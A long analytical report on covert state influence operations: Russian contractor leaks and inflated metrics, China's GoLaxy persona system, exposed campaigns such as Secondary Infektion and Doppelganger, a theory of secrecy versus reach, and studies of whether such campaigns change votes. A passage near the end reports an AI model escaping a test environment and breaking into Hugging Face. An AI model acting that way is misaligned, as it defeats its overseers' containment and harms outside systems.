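All these quotas measure output, so a contractor could meet every one without anyone reading a text, believing it or acting on it. A separate proposal for the Armenian encyclopaedia does set an audience target of 5,000 daily visitors within three months. It is dated 14 April 2026, so the three months would have ended five weeks after the Armenian election of 7 June, which the agency hoped to influence. Baker and Bengani found three such sites. The sites' internet provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after Nikol Pashinyan, the prime minister the agency opposed, won decisively.

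A language model could raise these totals tenfold at little cost, and the sponsor would know no more about the effect.

### How contractors inflate results

The agency reported that its "Russian Digital Army" had posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. That is about 280,000 a day from an organisation whose records list eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". Even if the bots posted that many, the total doesn't show how many people read them. Rid also looked at logs of individual comments, where uneven gaps between posting and taking a screenshot convinced him that people had done that work by hand.

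View counts can overstate how many people a story reached. In June 2025 a fake news video claimed that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought his mother a flat in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. An internal report credited the story with 86 million views. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* notes that this was an estimate of potential views, which RFE/RL could not verify. The internal report attributes about 10 million views to 19 unnamed "project contractors", leaving nearly 90% to other people. Two of the posts that RFE/RL found still online had about 2 million and 1.5 million views. These are large numbers for an invented story but a small fraction of 86 million, and some viewers will have seen the post more than once or scrolled past it.

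A similar report claims 10.6 million views for a false story that Pashinyan had bought a villa in Marseille, against 1.1 million for articles debunking it. Seventeen contractors accounted for about 2 million of the story's views. Bernays told the Kremlin official that the story had provoked a political confrontation in Armenia, and someone in another chat counted it as a success that Pashinyan had to deny it. Having to answer a lie is a real burden, but the files contain no evidence that the story lost him votes.

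Contractors also take credit for events with many other causes. The SDA's indicators of success included the far-right Alternative for Germany reaching 20% in the polls, and the agency reported "a serious success" when right-wing parties gained seats in the 2024 European elections. The Company claimed a decisive part in the alliance of the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, and said its media pressure helped prompt Niger to revoke a uranium licence held by the French company Orano. Peruchon and Layan warn that the Company's staff took credit for other organisations' achievements and passed over failures. One case did have a visible result. In Namibia, the Company forged a British letter about secret funding for the opposition, and the story drew an official denial. The Company itself put the reach at 1.7 million people.

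### Why the paymasters accept it

Rid argues that the agency's most important audience is its client. Its staff translated foreign press coverage of their work into Russian, added the newspapers' logos and sent the result to the Kremlin. One spreadsheet lists 163 press reports about the agency. A promotional video made for the Presidential Administration opens by mentioning Doppelganger, the name Western investigators had given the campaign. Rid told Jurecic and colleagues that some Cold War officers later admitted overstating their results to get money and promotions.

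Pamment and Tsurtsumia, in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, reach a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 of the leaked files. They find that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency exploited countermeasures to strengthen its position. They write that "Being discovered is success", as quoted in *Weapons of mass confusion*, by onepercentrule.

The officials who pay also have reasons not to look too closely at the results. Sofia Zakharova, the Presidential Administration official who oversees the work, boasted at a meeting in 2023 that Americans had "seriously published" a story her new team had made up about child abductions. She also had superiors to satisfy, and in one chat she was waiting for approval from "SVK", apparently Sergei Kiriyenko, Putin's first deputy chief of staff. Another reason appears in a leaked message that describes influence campaigns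 as a way to "maintain the image of a superpower". If that is the aim, a newspaper article expressing alarm about Russian interference is a result, and contractors who deliver one aren't cheating the client.

The reports are partly realistic, however. In its analysis of the 2024 elections, the agency warned that far-right success did not always help Russia, and gave the example of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who supports Ukraine. Somebody there could distinguish favourable headlines from useful outcomes. But in the same document the agency still presented the elections as a success, because the world perceived them as one.

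### What GoLaxy sold and what it deployed

GoLaxy's files require even more caution, because much of the material is a sales pitch. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* reports on an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group. GoLaxy offered a system that would follow political events, identify influential people, write material for each audience and distribute it through hundreds of automated accounts. It claimed to have identified about 3,000 key figures among 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users. In a separate project, it planned at least 100 personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. The clients it listed include a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan.

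The evidence for the monitoring is stronger than the evidence for the personas. The files contain a finished weekly report from late 2023 that tracked 634,448 online items before Taiwan's elections. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four fake accounts to GoLaxy, partly because the company's engineers had followed or befriended two of them. The Record quotes the Vanderbilt researchers describing adaptable, lifelike personas already in use, but four accounts are weak evidence for that. More may exist undetected, since the system was meant to make accounts hard to identify.

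According to GoLaxy's own papers, money was short and it was hard to build convincing accounts in bulk without being caught, particularly on Facebook. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a report for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, Ohlberg (2026) explains that GoLaxy tried to make each persona behave like one person with one device in one time zone. This makes the accounts harder to link to one another, but each one takes more work. Ohlberg concludes that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing and that most Chinese systems depended on human operators.

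She also shows that GoLaxy belongs to a large industry with mainly domestic customers. Since 2016 Beijing has required government bodies at every level to respond quickly to public anger online, and officials who fail to contain it risk their careers. Propaganda offices, police forces, hospitals and universities therefore buy monitoring and commenting services from many competing firms. Censors can remove whatever the commentators can't drown out in China, but they usually can't do so abroad. The firms also lack staff with good foreign languages. Language models help with that shortage, but they don't let a Chinese contractor delete its critics' posts on X.

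Russian files show a similar gap between talk and use. Rid found one reference to AI in the 2024 leak, a June 2023 memo telling staff to redo memes in the style of painters such as Monet and Kandinsky. By 2026, three of the eight planned projects involved AI. *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, a study by the London defence institute RUSI, examined how Russian state-linked groups, hacktivists and influencers discuss the technology online. They shared practical advice and recruited people with technical skills, but they also boasted about AI's power and worried that Western models would be used against Russians. The study doesn't cover senior intelligence planning, but it suggests that contractors' customers already want to hear about AI, whether or not it works. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports from a separate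 leak that a contractor failed to deliver an AI assistant planned for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

### How the secrets got out

Rid called the SDA a "very soft target" with unprofessional operational security. Its biggest mistake was writing things down, because Gambashidze's meeting notes gave the FBI the names of Kremlin officials and evidence of who was in charge, which hiring a private firm should have hidden.

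The first leak caused alarm in the Kremlin. In December 2024 Zakharova drew up questions asking Gambashidze why he had taken notes at closed meetings, whether he had planned to share them and whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service. She also asked Nikolay Tupikin, head of the partner firm Struktura, whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service and how a foreign agency had got into the network so easily. By June 2025 a colleague was sending her updates on efforts to disconnect webcams and microphones from office laptops and switch to Russian-made VPN software, and on how often Gambashidze came to the office.

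The staff also used pseudonyms in the chat, but a spreadsheet matched them to real people. Zakharova appeared as "Kristin Kiler", after the woman at the centre of a 1960s British spy scandal, though colleagues still addressed her as Sofia. After the first leak, staff exchanged messages about tightening security, and those messages became public in the second leak. Zakharova controlled the contractors through approvals, progress reports and budgets, and these records also exposed her. A sponsor could keep fewer records, but it would then know even less about what its money was buying.

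## Exposed online campaigns since 2014 and the trade-off between hiding and reaching people

Operators can hide a campaign by keeping fewer records or by abandoning accounts before investigators can study them. The longer an account posts, the more followers it collects and the more evidence it leaves. Since 2014 operators have tried accounts that post for years, accounts that post only once and have no followers, and several compromises between them.

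This section compares seven exposed campaigns. US prosecutors described the Internet Research Agency's campaign in an indictment in February 2018. A second indictment, in September 2024, covers payments to Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that published right-wing political videos. Neither indictment's allegations have been tested at trial. Meta, which owns Facebook, and other platforms disclosed many of the accounts behind Spamouflage, Doppelganger and Secondary Infektion, a Russian campaign built on forged documents. Reuters reporters Chris Bing and Joel Schectman revealed the US military's campaign against Chinese vaccines in June 2024. Independent researchers and European governments have traced Storm-1516, a pro-Russian campaign that spreads staged videos.

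| Campaign | Sponsor | Aim | Assets | Secrecy | Reach | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRA, in the US from 2014 | Yevgeny Prigozhin's companies | Deepen American divisions; in 2016, hurt Hillary Clinton | Long-lived personas, pages, adverts, rallies | Stolen American identities, rented US servers | Up to 126 million Facebook users | Journalists, then Facebook in 2017 |
| Secondary Infektion, from 2014 | Unknown organisation in Russia | Set Western countries against each other and Ukraine | Forgeries, single-use accounts | Very strict | Almost none, apart from one leak | Facebook found a few accounts in 2019 |
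| Spamouflage, from about 2017 | People linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Meta | Praise Beijing, attack its critics | Thousands of cheap accounts | Weak | Mostly its own accounts | Researchers and platforms, from 2019 |
| Doppelganger, from 2022 | Two Russian contractors working for the Kremlin | Reduce support for Ukraine | Cloned news sites, adverts | Hidden servers, but known contractors | 828,842 clicks in a partial count | Journalists and researchers in 2022 |
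| Tenet Media, 2023–24 | RT, the Russian state broadcaster | Amplify American divisions | Commentators with their own audiences | An invented investor, foreign shell companies | About 16 million YouTube views | US indictment in 2024 |
| US military accounts, Philippines, 2020–21 | US Defense Department | Discredit Chinese vaccines | At least 300 accounts, many posing as Filipinos | Weak; Facebook noticed in 2020 | Not established | Reuters in 2024 |
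| Storm-1516, from 2023 | Aligned with Russia; the EU names no sponsor | Discredit Ukrainian and Western leaders | Staged videos, fake news sites, paid influencers | Disposable sources | 5,000 to 4 million views per item | Researchers in 2023 |

The IRA reached the most people and was also the most patient. According to the indictment, its staff began studying American politics in 2014, and two of them toured the United States that year. By 2016 some of its groups had hundreds of thousands of followers. By then its wider project, which also covered audiences in Russia, was costing over $1.25 million a month. Running the operation for so long also helped Facebook link the accounts to one another once it started looking. Researchers have used survey data to study whether the campaign changed any votes.

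### Secondary Infektion

Secondary Infektion's operators made the opposite choice. In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo, Francois and colleagues traced at least 2,500 pieces of content that the operators posted in seven languages on more than 300 platforms between January 2014 and early 2020. The operators typically forged a letter, built a scandal around it on an internet forum, then posted translations elsewhere. The researchers found more than 250 suspected forgeries. The operation's name recalls the KGB's AIDS campaign, and one of the last stories in the collection claimed that the United States had made the Covid-19 virus in a secret laboratory in Kazakhstan.

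The campaign was less secretive at first. Its first persona, known as the "Blue Man" because his profile picture was a blue-tinted photograph of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, wrote at least 226 posts on six blogging sites. He was fluent, sarcastic and often foul-mouthed, and readers replied to him. The operators also ran personas in English and German, but they dropped most of them in mid-2016. Nimmo and colleagues don't know why. Publicity about the hack of the Democratic National Committee may have alarmed the operators, or they may have decided that the audience wasn't worth the risk.

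From then on, the operators created a new account for almost every post. On 8 June 2016 someone opened a Reddit account, used it 14 minutes later to post a story based on a forged letter about Ukraine, and never used it again. Another account, on a German-language website about China, was active for seven minutes. The campaign was very hard to reconstruct because investigators who found one account learned almost nothing about the others.

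It also meant that every story came from an account with no followers. Many Reddit communities automatically rejected the posts because the accounts were less than a day old. The operators could see this but did not change their approach. People who did see the posts often mocked them, and one German forum user asked the author whether he worked in a troll factory.

Poor writing was a second handicap. The English contained phrases such as "first the Europe, then the world", and a forged letter misspelled the name of the Swedish official who had supposedly signed it. Nimmo and colleagues think these errors probably help explain why the stories failed in every language except Russian. The Blue Man wrote well and kept the same identity for years, while most of the foreign-language accounts did neither, so we can't tell which difference mattered more. A language model would have fixed the grammar,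 but it would not have got a 14-minute-old account past Reddit's filters or given it any readers.

A few stories spread because someone who already had an audience repeated them. In 2015 a forged letter claimed that Ukraine was lobbying for a Nobel Peace Prize for its president. A writer for a Canadian conspiracy website wrote an article treating the letter as genuine, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik picked up the article in three languages. This was information laundering of the kind used in the Cold War, though nobody has shown that Sputnik's editors knew where the letter came from.

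The campaign's one real success came in October 2019, when its accounts posted apparently genuine documents about trade talks between the United States and Britain. The posts attracted little notice until someone emailed the documents to British activists and the Labour Party. Shortly before the general election, the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, presented them to the press. That would put the leak at Category Five on the Breakout Scale. Reuters reported in 2020 that suspected Russian hackers had taken the documents from a former trade secretary's email account. The campaign was still using throwaway accounts, but this time the documents were real and reached people whom journalists already followed.

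Facebook exposed a small group of the accounts in May 2019, and output fell sharply. The operators almost stopped posting in English but continued in Russian. Recorded Future (2021), a threat intelligence company, found the campaign still below its earlier peak and focused on Eastern Europe. In 2022 it spread a false report that Volodymyr Zelensky had killed himself, according to research by the security firm Mandiant reported in Dark Reading's *Pro-Russian Information Operations Escalate in Ukraine War*. The campaign has since gone dormant. No investigator has publicly identified the organisation behind it, so the secrecy succeeded in hiding who ran it. Nimmo and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been trying to meet production quotas rather than reach readers, which would fit the quotas in the Social Design Agency's leaked plans.

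### Maschmeyer's trilemma

The security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer has a theory about why secret operations disappoint their sponsors. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), defines subversion as secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system of rules and practices in order to turn that system against an adversary. He argues that three things trade off against one another:

- *Speed* is the time from the start of an operation until it produces effects.
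- *Intensity* combines the severity of the effects on each target with the number of targets.
- *Control* is the operator's hold over the exploited system and over the effects produced through it.

Maschmeyer concludes that an operator can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control. An operator who hurries has less time to study the target, makes more mistakes and is more likely to lose control. Going after more targets gives more people a chance to notice. An operator can work carefully on a large scale, but only very slowly. A fast and intense operation will probably fail or have unintended consequences, and a fast and well-controlled one will probably achieve too little to matter.

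He developed the theory for hacking and tested it on five disruptive cyber operations in Ukraine. In a shorter version in Lawfare, he explains that older forms of subversion, which exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, face the same trade-offs. In an influence campaign, the exploited system is a country's media, platforms and online communities. Intensity is how many people the material reaches and how much change it causes. Control means staying unidentified and getting the effect the sponsor wanted.

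Healey (2022) objected that the theory's conclusion of limited usefulness ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that such operations tend to work less well when the goal is more important and urgent.

Secondary Infektion fits the theory well. Its operators were quick, publishing their first attack on Turkey a week after it shot down a Russian jet on 24 November 2015. They also hid their identity for years, but as a result they had almost no audience. The trade documents had far more effect, but hackers first had to obtain them, and the operators could not control what happened next. Labour lost the election, but it is unclear whether the operators wanted that.

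Doppelganger is a harder case. Its operators cloned news sites, including *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel*, and advertised the copies through Facebook pages that they used once and abandoned. They worked fast and in bulk, and journalists and researchers exposed them within about seven months. Meta publicly named the two Russian contractors in December 2022, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), an updated archive of research on the campaign. By Maschmeyer's account, a sponsor who gives up so much control might hope for more intensity in return.

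The operation drew few readers. Bavaria's domestic intelligence service obtained data from two of its servers covering May 2023 to July 2024, which showed 7,983 campaigns and 828,842 clicks, or about 104 clicks per campaign. The count leaves out the operation's first 15 months and probably many later campaigns, but even several times as many clicks would be few for so much work. The theory limits how much secrecy and reach an operation can have together, but it doesn't imply that giving up secrecy will bring readers. A cloned newspaper site can look like *Der Spiegel* but has none of its distribution, because regular readers go to the real address.

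Doppelganger also weakens Maschmeyer's assumption that discovery usually ends a subversive operation. A hacked company can fix the vulnerability, but the victim of an influence campaign can only get accounts removed, and the operator can then buy new web addresses. The leaked files also suggest that some sponsors value the publicity. The campaign was still running in 2025, after the EU sanctioned the contractors in July 2023 and the United States did in March 2024.

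### Borrowing an audience

The Tenet Media case shows how to reach people quickly without building an audience first. Prosecutors allege that two RT employees sent nearly $10 million to the company, which spent most of it on well-known American commentators. The supposed source of the money was an invented investor called "Eduard Grigoriann". In less than a year Tenet published about 2,000 videos, which drew some 16 million views on YouTube, at roughly 60 cents a view.

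RT had to give up much of its control. The commentators said they had been deceived about the funding, and RT's staff had to pass requests through the company's founders. The staff also left bank transfers and messages for investigators to find. Many viewers would have watched these commentators anyway. Like the CIA with *Encounter*, RT was partly paying to circulate views the commentators already held.

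The US military used ordinary fake accounts for its campaign in the Philippines. Bing and Schectman found that the campaign ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021 and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines, using a Tagalog slogan that meant "China is the virus". China's Sinovac vaccine was the first to become widely available to Filipinos. Facebook executives warned the Pentagon in summer 2020 that their staff had easily spotted the accounts, but the campaign continued for about another year.

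The vaccine campaign put at risk the health of the people it was aimed at. Its effect on vaccination is unknown, and many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a dispute over a dengue vaccine in 2017. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined a separate set of covert pro-Western accounts, aimed mostly at Central Asia and the Middle East, which Meta later linked to people associated with the US military. Most of their posts got no more than a handful of likes or shares, and only 19% of the covert accounts had over 1,000 followers. A larger budget and a democratic sponsor evidently don't solve the problem of finding an audience.

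### How operators adapted after exposure

Storm-1516 uses separate accounts and sites to plant and spread a story, while Secondary Infektion's throwaway accounts tried to do both alone. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University described Storm-1516's method in December 2023. A supposed whistleblower or journalist makes an accusation in a video on a new or obscure account. A fake news site, or a real one that accepts paid articles, then reports the video, and influencers share the article. In an early case, a man posing as an Egyptian journalist claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a villa on the Red Sea. The first account can be disposable because it only has to give the next site something to cite, much as the *Patriot* letter did for Soviet newspapers.

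According to the EEAS, Storm-1516 nearly doubled its output in 2025. It set up 453 websites in five networks, for German, American, French, Moldovan and general audiences. It had relied on Telegram channels to spread its stories, but that year it increasingly used contracted influencers. It also used footage filmed offline, including scenes of polling stations for the Moldovan election.

Paying influencers is cheap, but they can later reveal who paid them. In 2024 an American influencer told CNN that a pro-Kremlin activist had paid them $100 to post a video in which a supposed Haitian immigrant boasted of voting illegally. US intelligence agencies attributed the video to Russian influence operators.

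The EEAS gives two different judgements of Storm-1516. One passage groups it with Operation Overload, a campaign whose AI-generated videos average viewers can easily recognise as fake, and calls their impact low. Another calls Storm-1516 the only network the EEAS mapped that can attract real engagement and enter genuine public debate. Both could be true if the AI videos mostly fail and the stories that paid influencers pick up sometimes succeed, but the EEAS doesn't break the figures down that way, and a range of 5,000 to 4 million views is too wide to settle the question.

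Other operators adapted to keep working rather than to reach more people. Doppelganger's staff sent readers through chains of intermediate web addresses and showed each page only to visitors from the target country, making the pages harder for outsiders to check. In August 2024 Meta published more than 6,000 technical traces of the campaign, 96% of which were addresses of this kind that it had already blocked. By 2025 Doppelganger appeared to have given up on Meta's platforms but was still active on X.

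The IRA's successors hired local people. In 2025 Meta disrupted two campaigns aimed at Africa that paid local people to post, probably on behalf of operators in Russia.

Spamouflage has changed its method but still hasn't found an audience. The EEAS describes one group of accounts posing as a dissident and posting a video full of false accusations. A second group posts the video in replies to government bodies, and a third posts screenshots and demands action against the dissident. In 2025 some of these videos used AI to imitate the person. One made it appear that a dissident was accusing the Spanish government and a human rights group of corruption. Engagement stayed low, but it is a poor measure of the effect here, because someone who finds invented statements under their own name may stop speaking out even if few people saw them.

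### The picture in 2026

*The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, June 2026), by Google threat analysts, describes a Russian system that outlives its individual campaigns. Operators often keep using accounts and sites after exposure, and sometimes mock the people who exposed them. Operation Overload, which impersonates news organisations in short videos, emerged to support the war in Ukraine and has since moved on to other targets. Sadowski and Wahlstrom expect more Russian activity against the EU and NATO as the system returns to its pre-war aims. They also find that most similar-looking campaigns are reacting to the same events, not coordinating. They take the continued investment as a sign that the Kremlin thinks these methods work and are good value. The leaked contractor reports suggest another possible explanation, that officials are paying for inflated results.

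The EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025, involving about 10,500 websites and accounts. Of these incidents, 112 targeted Ukraine, 107 France, 94 Moldova, 71 Germany and 51 the United States. Among the roughly 3,000 most active channels, 90.5% were covert or had no open link to a state. Operation Overload released more than 700 videos, sometimes 20 in a day and often within 48 hours of a news event. One network of fake accounts on X boosted both Overload and Spamouflage, apparently because different customers had hired it. Investigators who identify a network boosting a campaign may therefore have found a supplier rather than the sponsor.

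*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, found that covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The company trained software to identify the accounts. The pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two, and more of them went quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. The typical account got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers, and even they averaged only 17 to 22 reactions per post.

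These figures need caution. The company looked only at X and excluded accounts made to spread a single story, so it would have missed most of Secondary Infektion. It also excluded deep-cover accounts that post about another country's politics without mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China. On average, its models were right about 86% of the accounts they flagged, so about one in seven may have been genuine. If operators get better at imitating people, the software will miss more of their accounts, which would look like a decline. The company inferred the role of AI from the accounts' behaviour, and it shares its full report only on request. Its finding that a few accounts get nearly all the attention is more convincing, since it fits what other investigators found in different campaigns.

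Maschmeyer expects AI to make hacking more efficient but not more effective. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026), he discusses an OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It took 17,600 actions in four days, and the company detected it almost at once. Posting in bulk exposes influence campaigns similarly. But a model can also make it cheap to run a believable account for years before using it, which would ease the trade-off between hiding and reaching people in a way that faster writing would not.

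### Campaigns that nobody has caught

The table includes only exposed campaigns, and investigators do not find campaigns at random. The EEAS recorded 88% of its material on X, partly, it says, because data is much easier to get from X than from most other large platforms. Campaigns in private messaging groups will therefore be undercounted. Graphika could reconstruct Secondary Infektion only because the operators kept using the same mix of websites, forgeries and language errors. Operators who varied their methods could have posted just as much without anyone linking the posts to one campaign.

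The most serious gap in the evidence is that investigators would probably mistake a well-hidden, widely read campaign for ordinary opinion, and such a campaign would be the best evidence against the trade-off. The cases here support a narrower claim, that single-use accounts rarely find readers by themselves and that borrowing someone else's audience creates witnesses and payment records.

Exposure can also take years. Doppelganger ran for about six months before journalists described it, but Secondary Infektion ran for more than five years before Facebook found it, and the public learned of the Philippine campaign four years after it began. If careful operators started using AI agents in 2025, the evidence may not appear until 2029 or 2030.

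## Studies of whether past campaigns changed minds or votes

Exposing a campaign can reveal who ran it and how many people may have seen it, but not whether it changed anyone's vote. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not, and they rarely get a clean comparison. The few good studies find effects from television broadcasts and from foreign governments' open threats and promises, and little or nothing from fake social media accounts. That difference is partly real and partly due to small effects being very hard to detect.

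### Russian accounts on Twitter

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked the survey answers of 1,496 Americans to their Twitter accounts. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them three times between April and October 2016 and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and identified the Internet Research Agency (IRA) posts among them using data released by Twitter.

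An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one IRA post in their timelines in the eight months before the election. But in the final month, respondents received an average of about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median respondent received none. Ten per cent of respondents received 98% of the Russian posts. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the material mostly went to people who already favoured Donald Trump.

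The researchers found no meaningful relationship between receiving Russian posts and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, their general ideology or their vote. Their best estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote share by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

The posts are unlikely to have decided Wisconsin, unless they worked much better there than elsewhere or changed the minds of people who weren't on Twitter. Trump won the state, one of the closest, by 0.77 points. The estimate applies only to Twitter users, who made up about 21% of American adults. If 0.78% of them, the top of that interval, had switched to Trump, that would be about 0.16% of all adults. It would have moved the margin by about 0.33 points, because each voter who switches sides moves the margin by two votes.

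This is good but limited evidence about Twitter in 2016. The researchers could see which posts appeared in someone's timeline, but not which ones the person read. Exposure wasn't random, so people who received the posts may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. About 15 people, the top 1% of recipients, received 70% of the posts, so the study can't show much about the effects of heavy exposure. It also leaves out Facebook and the leaked Democratic emails.

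Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied the effect of interacting with IRA accounts, for example by liking a post or following an account. YouGov surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, once in October 2017 and again a month later. The researchers compared 44 people who first interacted with an IRA account between the two surveys with 1,106 who never had. They found no significant change in any of six measures, which included feelings about the other party, political ideology and the number of political accounts people followed.

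Bail and colleagues had only 44 people in one group, so their study could have missed a moderate effect. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Eady and colleagues, by contrast, could rule out effects above 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of their 18 attitude measures. Bail and colleagues also ran a longer comparison, from 2016 to 2018, with 213 people who had interacted with IRA accounts, and again found no effect on ideology. People were most likely to interact with those accounts if they mainly followed politicians from their own party, which suggests that the IRA was mostly talking to people with settled views.

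The evidence is mixed. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper which found that Twitter users changed how often they posted, and in what tone, after IRA bots contacted them. The working paper describes this as a correlation, and the finding concerns how people tweeted, not what they believed or how they voted.

### How small an effect a study can miss

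Suppose researchers compare 5,000 voters who saw a campaign with 5,000 similar voters who did not, and each group splits about evenly between two candidates. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it would vary by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 5,000) = 0.01, or one percentage point.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 2 points, so even if the researchers find no difference, they can't rule out an effect of half a point. If a campaign reached every voter and 0.5% of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin between the candidates would change by a full point, which would have been enough to reverse the result in Wisconsin.

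Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. Researchers would need about 80,000 people in each group to bring it down to half a point.

Eady and colleagues got a margin of error of about one point from only 1,496 people because they compared each person's vote with their earlier preference. Few people change sides during a campaign, so there is less random variation to hide an effect. But researchers can only do this if they recruit their panel before the campaign starts, when they don't know which accounts are fake. Eady and colleagues could do it because they already had the panel's timelines when Twitter identified the accounts.

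### Russian television in Ukraine

The best evidence that foreign propaganda can change votes comes from Ukraine's border with Russia. Russian analogue television signals spilled over into Ukraine, but hills and other terrain left some places with a good picture and their neighbours with none. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compares these places in Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, held soon after Russia annexed Crimea, using polling-district results and a voter survey.

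Politicians who opposed the new Ukrainian government won more votes where people could watch Russian television. Viewers who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates moved further towards them, while those who disliked Russia either didn't change or moved away. The overall effect favoured Russia because the area had a history of voting for pro-Russian candidates. The same broadcasts might have backfired in western Ukraine, where such candidates did badly. A survey also showed that viewers' attitudes had changed, so Russian television was not merely getting existing supporters to the polls.

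In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) found an even clearer effect inside Russia. In the 1999 parliamentary election, the government's party did 8.9 percentage points worse in areas that could receive the only national channel independent of the government. This shows how much one source can matter when viewers have few others, though it was neither a foreign nor a covert campaign.

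### Open and secret interventions in elections

In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, the political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to help one side win another country's election. That was about one in every nine competitive national elections. The methods included campaign money, forged documents, sudden increases in foreign aid and public threats.

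Levin analysed 698 elections in 121 countries. He predicted the governing party's share of the vote from its previous result, the state of the economy, the number of parties and similar factors, and then added whether a great power had intervened and for which side. On average, an intervention raised the favoured side's share by about 3 percentage points. Overt interventions, which ordinary voters knew about, raised it by 5.4 points, and covert ones by 2.3. In most versions of his model, the covert estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

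The claim that overt interventions work better is uncertain. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the 3-point gap between them has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so there may be no gap. Great powers also don't choose elections at random. Levin argues that they avoid hopeless candidates and that likely winners refuse their help. He also reran the analysis on 139 closely matched elections and got an average effect of 3.5 points. A review of his later book by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) still found it extremely difficult to separate the effects of interventions from everything else that influences voters. That seems a fair criticism, because a government can decide where to intervene using information that the model leaves out.

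The 2000 election in Yugoslavia is an example of a successful overt intervention. A few days before the vote, the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions if President Slobodan Milosevic lost. His main opponent, Vojislav Kostunica, won 51.7% in the first round. Levin (2017), in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, estimates that without American help the two would have been almost level, at about 46.5% and 43.4%.

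### Why broadcasts and open threats show effects

A television channel can fill an evening with one side's account of events, whereas the IRA's posts made up about 4 of the 145 political posts a day in an average timeline. Russian television also reached Ukrainians during a revolution and the start of a war, when they were forming opinions on new questions. The 2016 American election had two famous candidates and heavy news coverage, and even domestic campaigns struggle to change votes in those conditions. Eady and colleagues cite research that found Facebook adverts and campaign videos changed about 0.7% of votes, and they treat this as an upper limit on what the IRA's Twitter posts could have achieved.

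An open threat or promise works differently because it changes what voters will get. A Yugoslav voter who wanted sanctions to end had good reason to vote for Kostunica, whatever he thought of American motives. In the Ralph Bunche Institute interview *Inside Jobs*, Levin explains that a government acting openly can also spend more, because it doesn't have to hide the money, and can speak to voters directly. He adds that successful interventions are usually "inside jobs", in which the party receiving help tells the foreign government what will work. Someone running fake accounts from a rented server usually has no such adviser. Levin thinks AI won't fix this, because knowing which false stories change votes is harder than producing them.

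The gap is also partly due to how researchers study each method of influence. Peisakhin and Rozenas had election results from places that differed mainly in television reception, and Levin had results from hundreds of elections. Researchers studying Twitter had to rely on small panels of volunteers. None of these study designs would reliably detect a fake account campaign with an effect of 0.3 points.

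Levin thinks the Russian intervention of 2016 decided the election, through the leaked emails rather than the IRA's posts. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* reports his argument that people who looked at the documents on WikiLeaks were more likely to vote for Trump, and that many people in swing states searched Google for them. But people who already disliked Hillary Clinton had more reason to look for her campaign's emails. To tell whether the emails changed votes, researchers would need to know how the same people planned to vote before the leak. Still, the emails were genuine and journalists covered them heavily, so they had a much better chance of affecting the election than the IRA's posts did.

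### The 2024 and 2026 elections in the United States

US intelligence agencies completed a classified assessment of the 2024 presidential election in 2025. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) describes the assessment, citing anonymous sources. The agencies found that Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns. Russia's was the largest and aimed to help Trump and damage Kamala Harris, while China targeted particular races. The agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered.

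The sources don't explain what the agencies counted as success. Intelligence agencies are well placed to learn what a foreign government ordered and whether anyone tampered with voting machines. They don't survey panels of voters, so their finding can't rule out a small effect on opinion.

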